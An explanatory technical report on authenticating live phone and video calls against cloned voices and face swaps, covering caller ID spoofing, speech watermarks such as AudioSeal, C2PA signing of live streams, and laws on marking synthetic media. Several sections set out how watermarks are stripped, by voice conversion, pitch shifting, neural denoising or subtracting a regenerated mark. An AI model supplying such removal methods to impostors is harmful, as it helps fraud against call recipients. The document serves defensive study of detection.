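# Provenance and authentication for real-time synthetic voice and video

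## What has to be proved on a live call

Call authentication means establishing, during a phone or video call, where the call comes from and who is on it. For most of the telephone's history, people did this by recognizing the voice and, later, by checking the number on the screen. Neither method is safe now. Callers can make a phone display a number other than their own (caller ID spoofing), and voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them, is now fast enough for conversation. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes an early case from 2019, in which an AI imitation of a chief executive's voice cost a British energy company $243,000.

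Engineers built the best-known defences against synthetic media mainly for stored files. A watermark is a signal hidden in audio or video that a matching detector can find. C2PA, an open standard, attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin, or provenance, to a picture or recording. Both methods are harder to use on a live call, so phone companies, app makers and regulators also try to authenticate the number, the account or the person behind the call.

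### Three questions and four calls

Someone who picks up a call may want to know which number or account is calling, which person or organisation is behind it, and whether software produced the voice or face. People treat these as one question because answering one used to answer the others. If the call came from Anna's number, Anna was the caller and the voice was her own. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing caller ID spoofing with "voice spoofing", its term for the cloning of a trusted voice. A phone fraud can use either, both or neither.

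In the first case, an attacker spoofs a bank's number and clones the voice of an adviser the customer knows. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against this kind of attacker, who falsifies the caller ID and feeds recorded or synthetic speech into the call. A working check on the number would expose the call however good the voice was.

Verifying the caller's number does nothing against a cloned voice on the attacker's own number. In 2025 someone impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to prominent Americans. According to Fortune (2025), some recipients heard a voice like Wiles's, which AI may have generated, and the calls did not come from her number. If the impostor called from their own number, number verification would have passed the call. Some lawmakers became suspicious because the caller asked things about President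 Trump that Wiles should have known, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Krebs on Security (2025).

Recognizing the account a call comes from doesn't prove who is calling, because the account may have been hijacked. The Standard reports that Hong Kong police counted 2,020 hijackings of messaging accounts in seven months, nearly all on WhatsApp. In one case the police described, a businessman lost more than HK$10 million to a deepfake voice message that imitated his father. That message was recorded, but someone making a live call from a stolen account would also appear as the real contact and could study the account's chat history.

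The last call involves no deception. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces the term "voice cloning" to work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, who can lose their speech. A caller might also speak through live translation or have an AI assistant book a table. The assistant complicates the question of identity because the person responsible for the call never speaks on it. The restaurant needs to know on whose behalf the software is calling.

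| Call | Is the displayed number or account the real one? | Is the caller who they claim to be? | Is the voice synthetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone on a spoofed number | No | No | Yes |
| Clone on the attacker's own number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clone on a hijacked account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speech aid, translation or assistant | Yes | Yes, or acting for that person | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag the patient along with the three fraudsters. Checking phone numbers, even perfectly, would stop only one of the three. The middle column separates honest from dishonest calls, but it is the hardest to fill in.

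### From microphone to loudspeaker

Any proof that a caller offers has to reach the listener, and the phone network can damage it on the way. Suppose Anna takes three seconds to say, "It's Anna, can you ring the clinic for me?" The microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, and the phone immediately alters them to subtract echo, suppress background noise and even out the loudness. Noise suppression can treat a watermark already in the speech as more noise to remove.

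Then the phone compresses the result. A traditional narrowband call carries 8,000 samples a second, so Anna's sentence becomes 24,000 samples, and nothing above 4,000 hertz survives. The compression also discards detail that a listener would hardly miss, which is where a designer would want to hide an inaudible watermark.

The voice channel carries only speech, so it cannot carry a signed record like the one C2PA attaches to a file. The caller's number travels separately, in the signalling messages that set up the call. Altwlkany and colleagues describe the two main signalling protocols: SS7, which dates from the 1970s and still runs the older network, and SIP, which serves internet calls. Neither has a built-in check that the calling number is true, because their designers assumed only trusted carriers would take part.

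If Anna's carrier has no direct link to the number she dialled, it passes the signalling and the audio through one or more intermediate carriers, perhaps in other countries. Where two carriers use different protocols, a gateway translates between them and drops anything that has no counterpart in the older protocol. This includes the signatures of STIR/SHAKEN, the system phone companies use to vouch for a caller's number. A gateway may also decompress the speech and compress it again by another method, which damages a watermark a second time.

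Where a call crosses the internet, the speech travels in packets, some of which arrive late or never. The receiving equipment waits briefly to put them in order and fills the gaps with plausible sound. A watermark loses whatever parts were in the missing packets, and its detector may fall out of sync with the audio. Finally, playback through a loudspeaker adds the acoustics of the room.

Rabhi and colleagues simulated many of these distortions. They hid a 16-bit message in telephone speech, with one bit in every 40 milliseconds. They recovered all 16 bits correctly in 67 per cent of runs on clean audio, but in fewer than 20 per cent under white noise or band-pass filtering, which keeps only a middle range of frequencies. Error correction and repetition can repair much of the loss, but they take time.

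A file is easier to authenticate than a live call. An investigator can spend a day on a file, run three detectors, read the signed record and compare copies. If the first verdict was wrong, the evidence is still there to re-examine a year later with better tools. A call leaves no audio unless somebody recorded it. The carriers' records can help to trace its route, but by then the victim may have sent the money. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) points out that most tools for detecting manipulated media work after the event, and that detection during a call remains a significant technical problem.

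### The delay budget

Live conversation also limits how much delay is acceptable. Rabhi and colleagues put the limit at 200 milliseconds from end to end, beyond which people notice echo, talk over each other and become frustrated. Every step that handles the audio counts toward this total. Their own system waits for 40 milliseconds of speech to accumulate, then needs about 12 to mark it and 4 to read the mark at the far end. They simulate network delays of up to 120 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 176.

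The limit applies to the speech itself, so a check that runs alongside the conversation can take longer without causing an audible lag. However, the listener is deciding whom to trust while the check runs.

An attacker has to stay within the same delay budget, but some tools are now fast enough that this limit no longer protects the listener. Live imitation usually relies on voice conversion, which keeps a speaker's words but changes the voice, whereas text-to-speech starts from writing. King cites two live converters whose developers report delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds. *MeanVC* (2025) runs on a single processor core but needs about 212 milliseconds, which exceeds the budget even before network delay. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the unavoidable wait to 20 milliseconds and, on a server processor, handles that much speech in just over one millisecond. It needs only a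 brief sample of the target's voice.

### How good live imitation is, and how well people detect it

Li and colleagues' system loses little quality by working live. Listeners rated its output 3.88 out of 5 for resemblance to the target and 3.81 for naturalness, while the best of three systems that process whole recordings scored 3.78 and 3.82. King explains that a live converter has access to almost none of the upcoming speech, so it copies the speaker's own timing and melody with little change. An impostor using Anna's voice therefore still has to imitate how Anna talks.

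Faces can now be faked in real time as well. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes a live face swap that needs one public photo, a consumer graphics card and a virtual camera, a program that feeds generated video into a calling app as if it came from a real camera. Whole bodies are harder to animate live, and the system described in *LiveAnimate* (2026) uses two H100 data-centre processors to animate a person from a single image at just under 20 frames a second.

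Listeners often mistake cloned voices for real ones. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service and played clips to about 600 people. One group heard a real voice followed by its clone and took the two for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. A second group, asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. Listeners labelled clones "human" 58 per cent of the time and real voices 62 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

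Detection accuracy varies between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews such studies and reports accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent in many of them. It also cites one in which participants recognised the clone of a professor they knew in only 37 per cent of cases, so knowing a voice evidently doesn't guarantee that a listener will detect its clone. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues tested scam scripts and found an accuracy of 37.5 per cent, worse than guessing. Their study had only 22 listeners and used stock AI voices, which Lavan and colleagues' listeners could tell from human ones fairly well. The scripts may explain some of the difference, since Bhatti and colleagues wrote the same "uh"s and pauses into the human and AI versions, and many listeners took these as signs of a person.

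All three experiments used finished recordings generated from text, and the listeners had nothing at stake. Live voice conversion over a bad line could sound worse, though a bad line also hides faults and gives the caller an excuse for them. Either way, listeners are poor judges of where a voice came from. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from that person.

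Software does better in some conditions, but King identifies two persistent weaknesses. Every detector labels some genuine speech as fake, and detectors struggle with generation methods that are new to them. Firc and colleagues tried to make face swaps easier for a video detector to catch by having callers do things that are hard to fake, such as turning the head or covering the mouth, in random order. Over 108 sessions, their system missed 2.8 per cent of the attacks and rejected 11.1 per cent of the genuine callers. These figures are rough because there were only six participants, but turning away one honest caller in nine would be a serious nuisance for a bank. Covering part of the face also made one of the two swapping tools harder to detect than when the caller sat still, perhaps because that tool has a setting that keeps hands in front of the false face.

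### Signatures, certificates, secrets and challenges

A verifier can ask the caller for something an impostor cannot produce, instead of judging the voice. Almost all such schemes draw on four ideas from cryptography.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Suppose a clinic's phone system signs the message "555-0100 calling 555-0142 at 10:04" with its secret key. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature. If someone changes one digit of the message, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can make a new signature that passes. The check shows that the holder of the secret key signed the message, but not who the holder is.

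A certificate links a public key to a name. It is a short statement, such as "This public key belongs to Riverside Clinic," signed by a body that the recipient already trusts. The recipient's phone checks this statement first and then the clinic's signature. The result is only as reliable as the issuer's checks on who requested the certificate. If a fraudster persuaded the issuer to provide a certificate in the clinic's name, every later check would succeed.

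Two parties who know each other don't need an issuer if they agree on a shared secret beforehand. Families can use a safe word, which a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion recommends in Arshad (2026), *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. A safe word costs nothing and works on any phone. But once someone has spoken it on a call, anybody who overheard or recorded it can use it on the next one, in what engineers call a replay attack.

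Challenge-response removes the flaw by requiring a different answer every time. Two sisters might agree in private on a particular book. When one rings, the other asks for the fourth word on page 90, and next time for the ninth word on page 12. An eavesdropper learns one word but not which book it came from. Phones use a fresh random number as the question, and the caller's device combines it with a stored secret in a calculation that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Because the number changes each time, a recording of an earlier answer is useless on a later call.

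A valid signature over a phone number is evidence of which number is calling, and a correct response to a challenge is evidence of who is calling if the secret has stayed with its owner. Neither check depends on how the voice was made, so a patient who uses a speech aid passes as easily as anyone else, including a thief holding the patient's unlocked phone.

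## Watermarks in live synthetic speech, and the laws that require marking

Signatures and shared secrets can show who is calling, but not whether software produced the voice. The company that runs the software can mark the speech as synthetic by hiding a watermark in it during generation. A listener's device can then search for the watermark instead of judging how natural the voice sounds.

Detecting synthetic speech without a watermark gets harder as speech generators improve. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared a watermark, AudioSeal, with a classifier trained to recognise speech from the Voicebox generator. Both separated Voicebox speech from untouched recordings without error. The team then ran the genuine recordings through a vocoder, a component that turns a compressed description of speech back into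 sound. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 70 and 91 per cent, apparently because it had learned to recognise the vocoder, while AudioSeal still made no mistakes.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, a generator that makes the watermark and a detector that finds it. The generator takes a stretch of speech and produces a much fainter signal of the same length, which the software adds to the speech as the watermark.

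People tend not to hear a faint sound when a louder one fills the same frequencies at the same time. During training, the developers therefore penalise the generator wherever the watermark is loud compared with the speech around it, so the watermark gets louder and quieter with the voice.

The detector takes audio at 16,000 samples a second and estimates the probability that each sample carries the mark. To classify a whole clip, it averages these probabilities and compares the result with a threshold, usually 0.5. Because it scores each sample separately, it can also find one synthetic sentence inside a genuine recording.

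The watermark can carry 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different numbers, so a company could give each version of its model its own number. Reading the number is harder than detecting the watermark. In a test with 10,000 possible versions and a range of edits to the audio, San Roman and colleagues traced 56 per cent of clips to the right version. They attributed about 12 per cent of the clips they detected to the wrong version.

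The developers train the two networks together on one-second clips. After the generator marks a clip, they pick five windows of a tenth of a second each. In each window they may replace the marked speech with the unmarked original, silence or another recording, or leave it unchanged. This trains the detector to find where a mark starts and stops. They then distort the clip with a filter, an echo, noise, a change of speed or compression, and they use a distortion more often if the detector handles it badly.

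The detector then scores the marked and unmarked versions, and training uses its errors to adjust both networks, so that the generator gets better at putting the mark where it will survive and the detector gets better at finding what is left of it. Training ran for 600,000 of these steps on 4,500 hours of speech.

### Compression, noise and deliberate removal

A watermark trained in this way survives the kinds of damage its developers anticipated. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) used 1,000 clips to test AudioSeal and a new design trained to withstand neural codecs, which are compression systems in which one network reduces speech to a short string of codes and another builds new speech from them. The figures below show the percentage of marked clips that each detector found when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked clips.

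| Treatment of the speech | AudioSeal | Juvela's design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.8 |
| Frequencies above 4,000 hertz removed | 100 | 69.4 |
| Opus compression, 32 kilobits a second | 100 | 92.4 |
| Background noise | 99.9 | 88.5 |
| Room reverberation | 81.7 | 25.4 |
| Mimi neural codec | 1.3 | 83.6 |
| SNAC neural codec | 1.0 | 80.0 |
| NanoCodec neural codec | 0.9 | 77.2 |

AudioSeal's results in the upper rows of the table are encouraging for ordinary calls, because a narrowband phone line also removes frequencies above 4,000 hertz and many calling apps use Opus. However, the three neural codecs reduced detection of AudioSeal's watermark to chance.

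Juvela trained the new design against the codecs Mimi and SNAC, and its watermark also survived NanoCodec, which was not used in training, fairly well. But the detector missed three in ten watermarks after the high frequencies were removed, and three in four in a reverberant room. For now, a speech service has to choose which kind of connection its watermark should survive.

Another approach adds the watermark earlier, while the model is generating the speech. A model such as Moshi produces speech by repeatedly choosing among small units of sound, and the watermark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) slightly biases those choices. After eight passes through an unfamiliar low-bitrate codec, the detector still found more than half of the marked clips in 12 of 14 combinations of model and codec. Speed changes are a separate problem, and *NeuMark* (2026) reports that they weakened every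 method it compared.

Noise suppression may be a more common threat than neural codecs. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested five speech watermarks on 200 five-second clips. Four of the five survived MP3 and Opus in every clip. When they added noise and then removed it with a neural denoiser, no method kept more than 4 per cent of its marks, even where the added noise was slight and the speech remained easy to understand. They meant this as an attack, but the noise suppression in phones and meeting apps could have the same effect.

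Gentler processing damages watermarks less. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Watermarking AI-Generated Speech using AudioSeal*, applied a conventional noise suppressor to 1,600 watermarked clips. The average detection score fell from nearly 1 to 0.47, which is below the usual threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.147, the detector still separated all the watermarked clips from the unmarked ones.

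There is little direct evidence on how well watermarks survive telephone codecs. In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested G.711, the codec of traditional digital phone lines. Their system marks a genuine caller's speech, but much of its audio design comes from AudioSeal. It detected 98 per cent of marks after G.711 and 97 per cent after Opus at 96 kilobits a second, but only 8 per cent after Opus at 48. It also falsely detected marks in nearly one in five unmarked clips, even before compression. AudioSeal survived much heavier Opus compression in Juvela's test, so the weakness is probably specific to this design. Neither study covers AMR or EVS, the codecs that carry most mobile calls.

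An impostor might also play a cloned voice from a laptop into a phone. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of attack, including re-recording marked speech from a loudspeaker. With the microphone half a metre away, only WavMark and Timbre kept their messages largely intact. At greater distances, most of the watermarks fell below 60 per cent of bits correct, where guessing would give 50. These figures are rough because the team used only five clips for each watermark.

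A pitch shift that kept the sound quality high defeated all nine watermarks. Voice conversion reduced detection to guesswork for every watermark the team tried it on. A fraudster could therefore buy watermarked speech from a commercial service and make the mark undetectable by running the speech through a voice converter that adds no watermark of its own.

Attackers do even better when they have the watermarking software. Faziludeen and colleagues used AudioSeal's generator to make a second watermark from speech that already had one, then subtracted the second watermark at five times its strength. The detection score fell below 0.1 with little loss of quality. San Roman and colleagues found that someone with the detector could raise its error rate by around 80 per cent while the speech still sounded good. They advise companies to keep the detector secret, which would be hard to do if every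 phone had one.

### Marking speech as it is spoken

Rabhi and colleagues argue that AudioSeal and competing systems don't suit live phone calls, because they work on at least a second of audio at a time and require 12,000 to 44,100 samples a second, while a narrowband call has 8,000. But AudioSeal still scored perfectly after everything above 4,000 hertz was removed from the audio, which suggests that the lower sampling rate need not prevent it from working.

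The one-second frame is a bigger obstacle, because collecting a full second of speech before marking it takes five times the 200-millisecond delay budget. Short replies are also a problem, since many phone replies last less than a second.

Text-to-speech software can generate and watermark a sentence faster than it plays it, so an AI assistant may need only a short pause before it starts speaking. Live voice conversion has no finished sentence to work on, so it must watermark each fragment as the speaker produces it.

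Streaming versions of watermarking tools mark audio in small chunks as it arrives. Version 0.2 of Facebook Research's *AudioSeal* works this way, carrying some calculations over from one chunk to the next. The project's page gives no figures for delay or for performance on phone lines.

Hao and colleagues do report delays for their software, which keeps a longer stretch of speech in memory but sends only the newest slice. Three recent iPhones took 15 to 24 milliseconds to mark 200 milliseconds of speech, and a Motorola phone from 2020 took 161. They report a total added delay of under 200 milliseconds, which could use up nearly the whole delay budget before the network adds anything.

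Rabhi and colleagues use 40-millisecond frames because shorter ones made the bits harder to detect and longer ones added too much delay. Each frame carries one bit, so a payload as long as AudioSeal's takes 640 milliseconds of speech. Their watermark carries an authentication message from a genuine caller, but a speech generator could use frames of the same length.

At least one large company already marks live synthetic speech. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page states that all audio from its models carries the company's SynthID watermark.

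### What a missing mark means

Watermarks can only identify synthetic speech from generators that add them. Even an open-source generator that adds one by default offers little protection, because someone running it on their own computer can delete the watermarking code. In Facebook Research's sample code, a single line adds the watermark.

Suppose 10,000 genuine callers and 10 impostors with cloned voices ring a bank. Half the clones come from services that mark their speech, and every mark survives the call. At the 1 per cent false-alarm rate that Juvela used, the detector flags 5 impostors and 100 genuine callers. Of the 9,905 callers it does not flag, 5 are impostors, or about one in 2,000, compared with about one in 1,000 before the check. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence at best that a caller is genuine, and it is no evidence if impostors switch to unmarked tools.

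A detected mark is much stronger evidence, provided that false alarms are far rarer than in this example, but it can still mislead. Faziludeen and colleagues added watermarks made for one person's speech to another person's, and the detector gave the result high scores. Someone who regrets a recorded remark could likewise add a mark to the recording and call it a fake, though an impostor on a live call has no reason to do this. Even a genuine mark shows only that the voice is synthetic, which is also true of a patient's speech aid.

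People can try to protect their own voices by marking the recordings they publish, hoping that a clone will inherit the mark. Wen and colleagues found that this worked with the Timbre watermark when an attacker trained a text-to-speech model on marked recordings. The model's speech carried the mark with about 100 per cent accuracy. Cloning from a short sample without such training removed the mark, and live impostors are more likely to use this method.

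Marking commercial synthetic speech can be useful even if some developers don't cooperate. Faziludeen and colleagues write that rogue operators will ignore the arrangement but most companies have an interest in complying. To avoid the mark, a fraudster then has to install and run an unmarked model, or remove the mark and perhaps accept worse sound. If the fraudster does neither, investigators can use the payload to identify the service, which may have payment and account records.

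Evidence about fraudsters' tools supports this only in part. The maker of the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 used ElevenLabs, a large commercial voice service, so at least one prominent impostor chose a company that could have marked the speech. But that message was recorded. For live imitation, fraudsters can use published voice converters, and the fastest of the three that Hao and colleagues tried needed 36 milliseconds to process the speech. Accounts of voice fraud seldom name the software, so there is no sound basis for estimating how much of it marking would affect. Marking probably does more against opportunists who use the easiest website than against organised groups that can set up a converter once and use it for thousands of calls.

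### What the law requires of live speech

According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Providers are the companies and developers that put AI systems on the market. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50.

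These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 proposal for an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, would have given generators already on the market until February 2027 to add marks. The proposed grace period did not cover generators launched after 2 August 2026. In June 2026, Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* still only assumed that the amendment would be adopted.

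A voluntary code explains how to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and its first section covers marking and detection, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Slaughter and May list digitally signed metadata and imperceptible marks among the methods, but the code prescribes no single technique, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*. On a phone call, only the imperceptible mark could reach the listener. The Act requires robust marking only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider whose mark is lost in a neural codec has not necessarily broken the law.

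Article 50(2) makes no exception for phone calls, so the provider of an AI assistant that calls a restaurant has to mark the assistant's synthetic audio. The Act exempts tools that don't substantially alter the user's input. A live voice converter keeps the speaker's words, but replacing one person's voice with another's is probably a substantial alteration. The article doesn't require phone companies to preserve the mark or look for it.

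Article 50 also requires providers to design the assistant so that the restaurant knows it is dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It requires anyone who uses a deepfake professionally to disclose it. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* explains that a deepfake has to resemble something that exists, such as a real person, and falsely appear authentic. A stock voice that resembles nobody therefore needs a hidden mark but no deepfake label. The code's first draft, from December 2025, proposed a visible sign throughout live deepfake video and a spoken notice for audio. Such rules help with honest uses, but impostors are unlikely to follow them because disclosure would reveal the deception.

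China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 to companies that offer generation services to the public there. Synthetic voices need a perceptible label, which can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm in the audio. The national standard's rhythm is Morse code for "AI". An interactive service may display a notice on its screen instead, but the person on the other end of a phone call would not see it. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, but a live call has no file. The measures encourage watermarks without requiring them. Online platforms that distribute content must check the metadata, but phone companies do not have to.

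California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators delayed from January to 2 August 2026, covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in synthetic audio, images and video, where this is feasible and reasonable, and give the public a free tool to detect it. The Act has no exception for audio sent over a phone line. From January 2027, an amendment also bars websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering any that add no disclosure, although copies already downloaded will keep working. The federal ruling on AI voices in robocalls concerns consent to the call and requires no watermark.

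The detection tool in California's Act takes an uploaded file or a link, which is of little use to someone on the phone. Google's public check is similar. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, users upload a clip and ask whether Google's AI created or altered it. A person who doubts a caller would have to record the call and submit the clip, and a negative answer would not rule out a voice from another company's software.

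## Signed provenance for live video

Publishers of genuine video can sign what they release rather than rely on others to mark synthetic media, which gives viewers reason to doubt an unsigned copy. C2PA, the open standard for signed records of origin, covered only finished files until January 2026, when version 2.3 added live streams. The new methods suit a broadcaster who sends the same video to many people, but a video call fails to meet most of the conditions they depend on.

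### How C2PA signs a finished file

Suppose a news agency has a finished video of a flood. Its software first writes statements about the video. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) calls these statements assertions. They can name the camera, list the edits and describe how the agency made the video. One contains a hash, which is a short number calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of those contents changes the hash.

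The software wraps the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with the agency's secret key. C2PA calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest, which is usually embedded in the file. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whose certificate goes with the key. If the agency later crops the video, it makes a new manifest that refers to the original.

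The hash cannot cover the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash. The software therefore lists the bytes to skip (4,213 in one example in the specification). It may also exclude other parts of the file, and the hash does not detect later changes to those parts. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls this "weak file integrity" and argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any bit.

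A player should be able to check the first minute of a long video without downloading the rest. To allow this, a publisher can build a Merkle tree by dividing the video into pieces, hashing each piece, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one remains. In a video of eight pieces, a player can check any piece using three other hashes and the final one. But the final hash depends on every piece. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) explains that a publisher can build the tree only after the last byte exists, so the method can't be used on a live interview while it is still in progress.

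Speed was another obstacle. Publishers like to keep their secret keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) judged that hardware too slow for low-latency live video. The alternative was to sign on the delivery network's servers, close to the viewers, but the paper considered those not secure enough.

### Signing a stream one segment at a time

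Internet broadcasters already cut live video into segments, typically one to ten seconds long, which a player downloads one after another. C2PA's live methods sign each segment separately. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance (SVTA), an industry group, publishes an open-source library that checks the signatures, and the library's documentation explains how the signatures work.

SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes the lighter method. The broadcaster begins with an initialization segment, which contains no pictures but carries a full manifest signed with the broadcaster's long-term key. The manifest includes the public half of a temporary key pair, the session key. For each later segment, the broadcaster's software hashes the video, adds a sequence number and signs the result with the secret half of the session key, producing a small message that travels with the segment.

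Session keys greatly reduce the speed problem. The long-term key can stay in secure hardware and sign only when the session key changes, while an ordinary server does the frequent signing with the session key. Anyone who steals a session key can use it only until it expires.

A player can check each segment as it arrives. Haller describes a demonstration by the software company Qualabs in which the player confirms that the signature belongs to the current session, that the hash matches the video and that the sequence numbers are continuous. It then displays a pass or a failure beside the picture and lets the viewer decide whether to keep watching.

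The heavier method puts a full manifest in every segment. According to SVTA's *Manifest Box Validation*, each manifest also includes the previous manifest's identifier, which links the segments into a chain. A viewer who joins halfway through can check a segment without first fetching an initialization segment, but the stream carries much more data.

### Missing and altered segments

If segments 41, 42 and 44 of a stream arrive but segment 43 does not, SVTA's library with session keys reports that 43 is missing and marks 44 as failed, even though the signature and hash of 44 are correct. Segment 45 should then pass. With a manifest in every segment, 44 fails because its manifest refers to segment 43, which the player never received. The viewer cannot tell from either result whether the network lost the segment or somebody removed it.

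An unsigned segment inserted between 41 and 42 would leave the numbering intact. The library doesn't report a segment without a signature as valid or invalid, and SVTA's sample code notes the missing signature and moves on. The player's designer therefore has to decide whether to warn the viewer. A signature might also arrive late. *Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures* (Sodagar, 2026), a draft for the International Telecommunication Union, suggests that players show such video as not yet verified instead of failed.

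Re-encoding changes the bytes, so the original hash no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. Broadcasters who offer several picture qualities can sign each version themselves, and a player can then switch between them. If another company re-encodes the stream, that company has to check the incoming signatures and sign its own version. The media server Norsk can link its new signature to the one it checked. When it has no verified original for a segment, it signs without the link and alerts the operator. With or without the link, the viewer has to trust the company that re-encoded the stream as well as the broadcaster.

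### What signing costs in data and delay

A stream of one megabit a second, divided into two-second segments, carries 250,000 bytes of video in each segment. A signature made with Ed25519, a widely used method, adds 64 bytes, and the hash, sequence number and packaging add more. In *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party*, Ramos-Chávez, Raad and colleagues (2026) reduced the total overhead to 0.56 per cent with session keys, which would be 1,400 bytes a segment in this example. They compare this with about 5 per cent, or 12,500 bytes here, in earlier work that put a manifest in every segment of low-bandwidth streams.

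The signer can't finish the hash until a segment ends, and the player can't check the segment until all of it has arrived. A service that already sends complete segments has this delay anyway, so signing adds only the computation time, about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. A service that sends every frame immediately would have to delay the video by two seconds or let people watch it before the player checks it.

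A two-second delay is ten times what people tolerate on a call. Shorter segments reduce the delay, but each segment's signed data stays about the same size, so it takes up a larger share of the stream.

| | Two-second segments | 40-millisecond segments |
|---|---|---|
| Video in each segment | 250,000 bytes | 5,000 bytes |
| Extra data with session keys (1,400 bytes) | 0.56% | 28% |
| Extra data with full manifests (12,500 bytes) | 5% | 250% |
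| Wait for the segment to end | 2 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

An engineer designing for calls could make the message much smaller, since the signature takes up only 64 of its 1,400 bytes. Including a full manifest in every segment would not be feasible.

### Trials in cameras, newsrooms and streaming

At the IBC trade show in 2025, Sony launched the first professional video camera with C2PA signing for journalists, according to Irdeto. Signing in the camera starts the record before the footage reaches an editor. In September 2026, Sony and Reuters presented a "near-live" system that they say keeps the chain of signatures intact through editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*).

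The German broadcaster WDR, Qualabs and the streaming company Unified Streaming demonstrated signed live and on-demand streams at a Las Vegas trade show in April 2026. Unified Streaming's *verifiable authenticity for streaming video achieved* (2026) presents this as the first end-to-end chain of its kind. Most of this work is still at the demonstration stage, and Haller warns that the set-up in the Qualabs demonstration is not ready for production. Priestley (2026) reports in *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity* that the television engineers' body SMPTE was still recommending more industry collaboration and possible new standards in November 2026.

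The live-streaming platform Streamplace signs video from ordinary users. Its server cuts each incoming stream into one-second chunks and signs each chunk with a secret key that the user supplies when the stream starts. The signature connects the video to the user's account, but it can't show what produced the pictures because the server adds it after receiving the video. A dishonest server could also sign other video with the same key.

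Broadcasters have good reasons to adopt signing, because impostors use their names and broadcasters control most of the equipment between the camera and the viewer. Players that don't support C2PA ignore the extra data, so a broadcaster can start signing without cutting off any viewers. But a forger can publish an unsigned fake, so the signature helps only viewers who know to expect it from that broadcaster and whose player checks for it. C2PA's live methods also don't yet cover MPEG-TS, the container format that most digital broadcasts use, so conventional television will have to wait.

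### Why a two-way call is harder

C2PA's live methods also don't cover WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers and many apps. WebRTC sends video as a continuous flow of small packets rather than as packaged segments, so there is nowhere to put C2PA's message.

The servers that connect group calls further complicate signing. If Anna is in a meeting with Ben, who has a weak phone connection, and Carla, who has a large screen, the server may send Carla the full picture of Anna and send Ben a smaller one with fewer frames. Some servers also decode everyone's video and combine it into a single picture, which no participant's device could have signed because the picture was created on the server.

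Moving the signature inside the compressed video solves part of this. *Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues (2025)* describe a design for three common video codecs in which the sender divides the stream into layers, such as a basic picture and extra frames that make movement smoother. The signature for the basic layer doesn't depend on the extra frames, so a server can drop them for Ben without making the rest fail verification. Each signature also covers a hash of the preceding stretch of video, to prevent anyone from removing or reordering stretches. Someone who joins midway cannot verify the first stretch they receive until the next one arrives.

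In *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content*, Morales Alastruey (2026) combined these signatures with C2PA manifests for a September 2026 demonstration. The demonstration sent live video through a WebRTC server to a viewer who could check it. This removes the packaging problem, but the video still flowed in only one direction.

Packet loss remains a problem because each signature covers a whole stretch of a layer, so a single lost packet makes that stretch unverifiable. A streaming player usually has a few seconds to re-request missing data, but a calling app often has to conceal the gap and carry on. A server that re-encodes or blends the video still invalidates the signatures, and if it signs the result, Ben has to rely on the meeting company to vouch for Anna's video.

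### What happens before the signature

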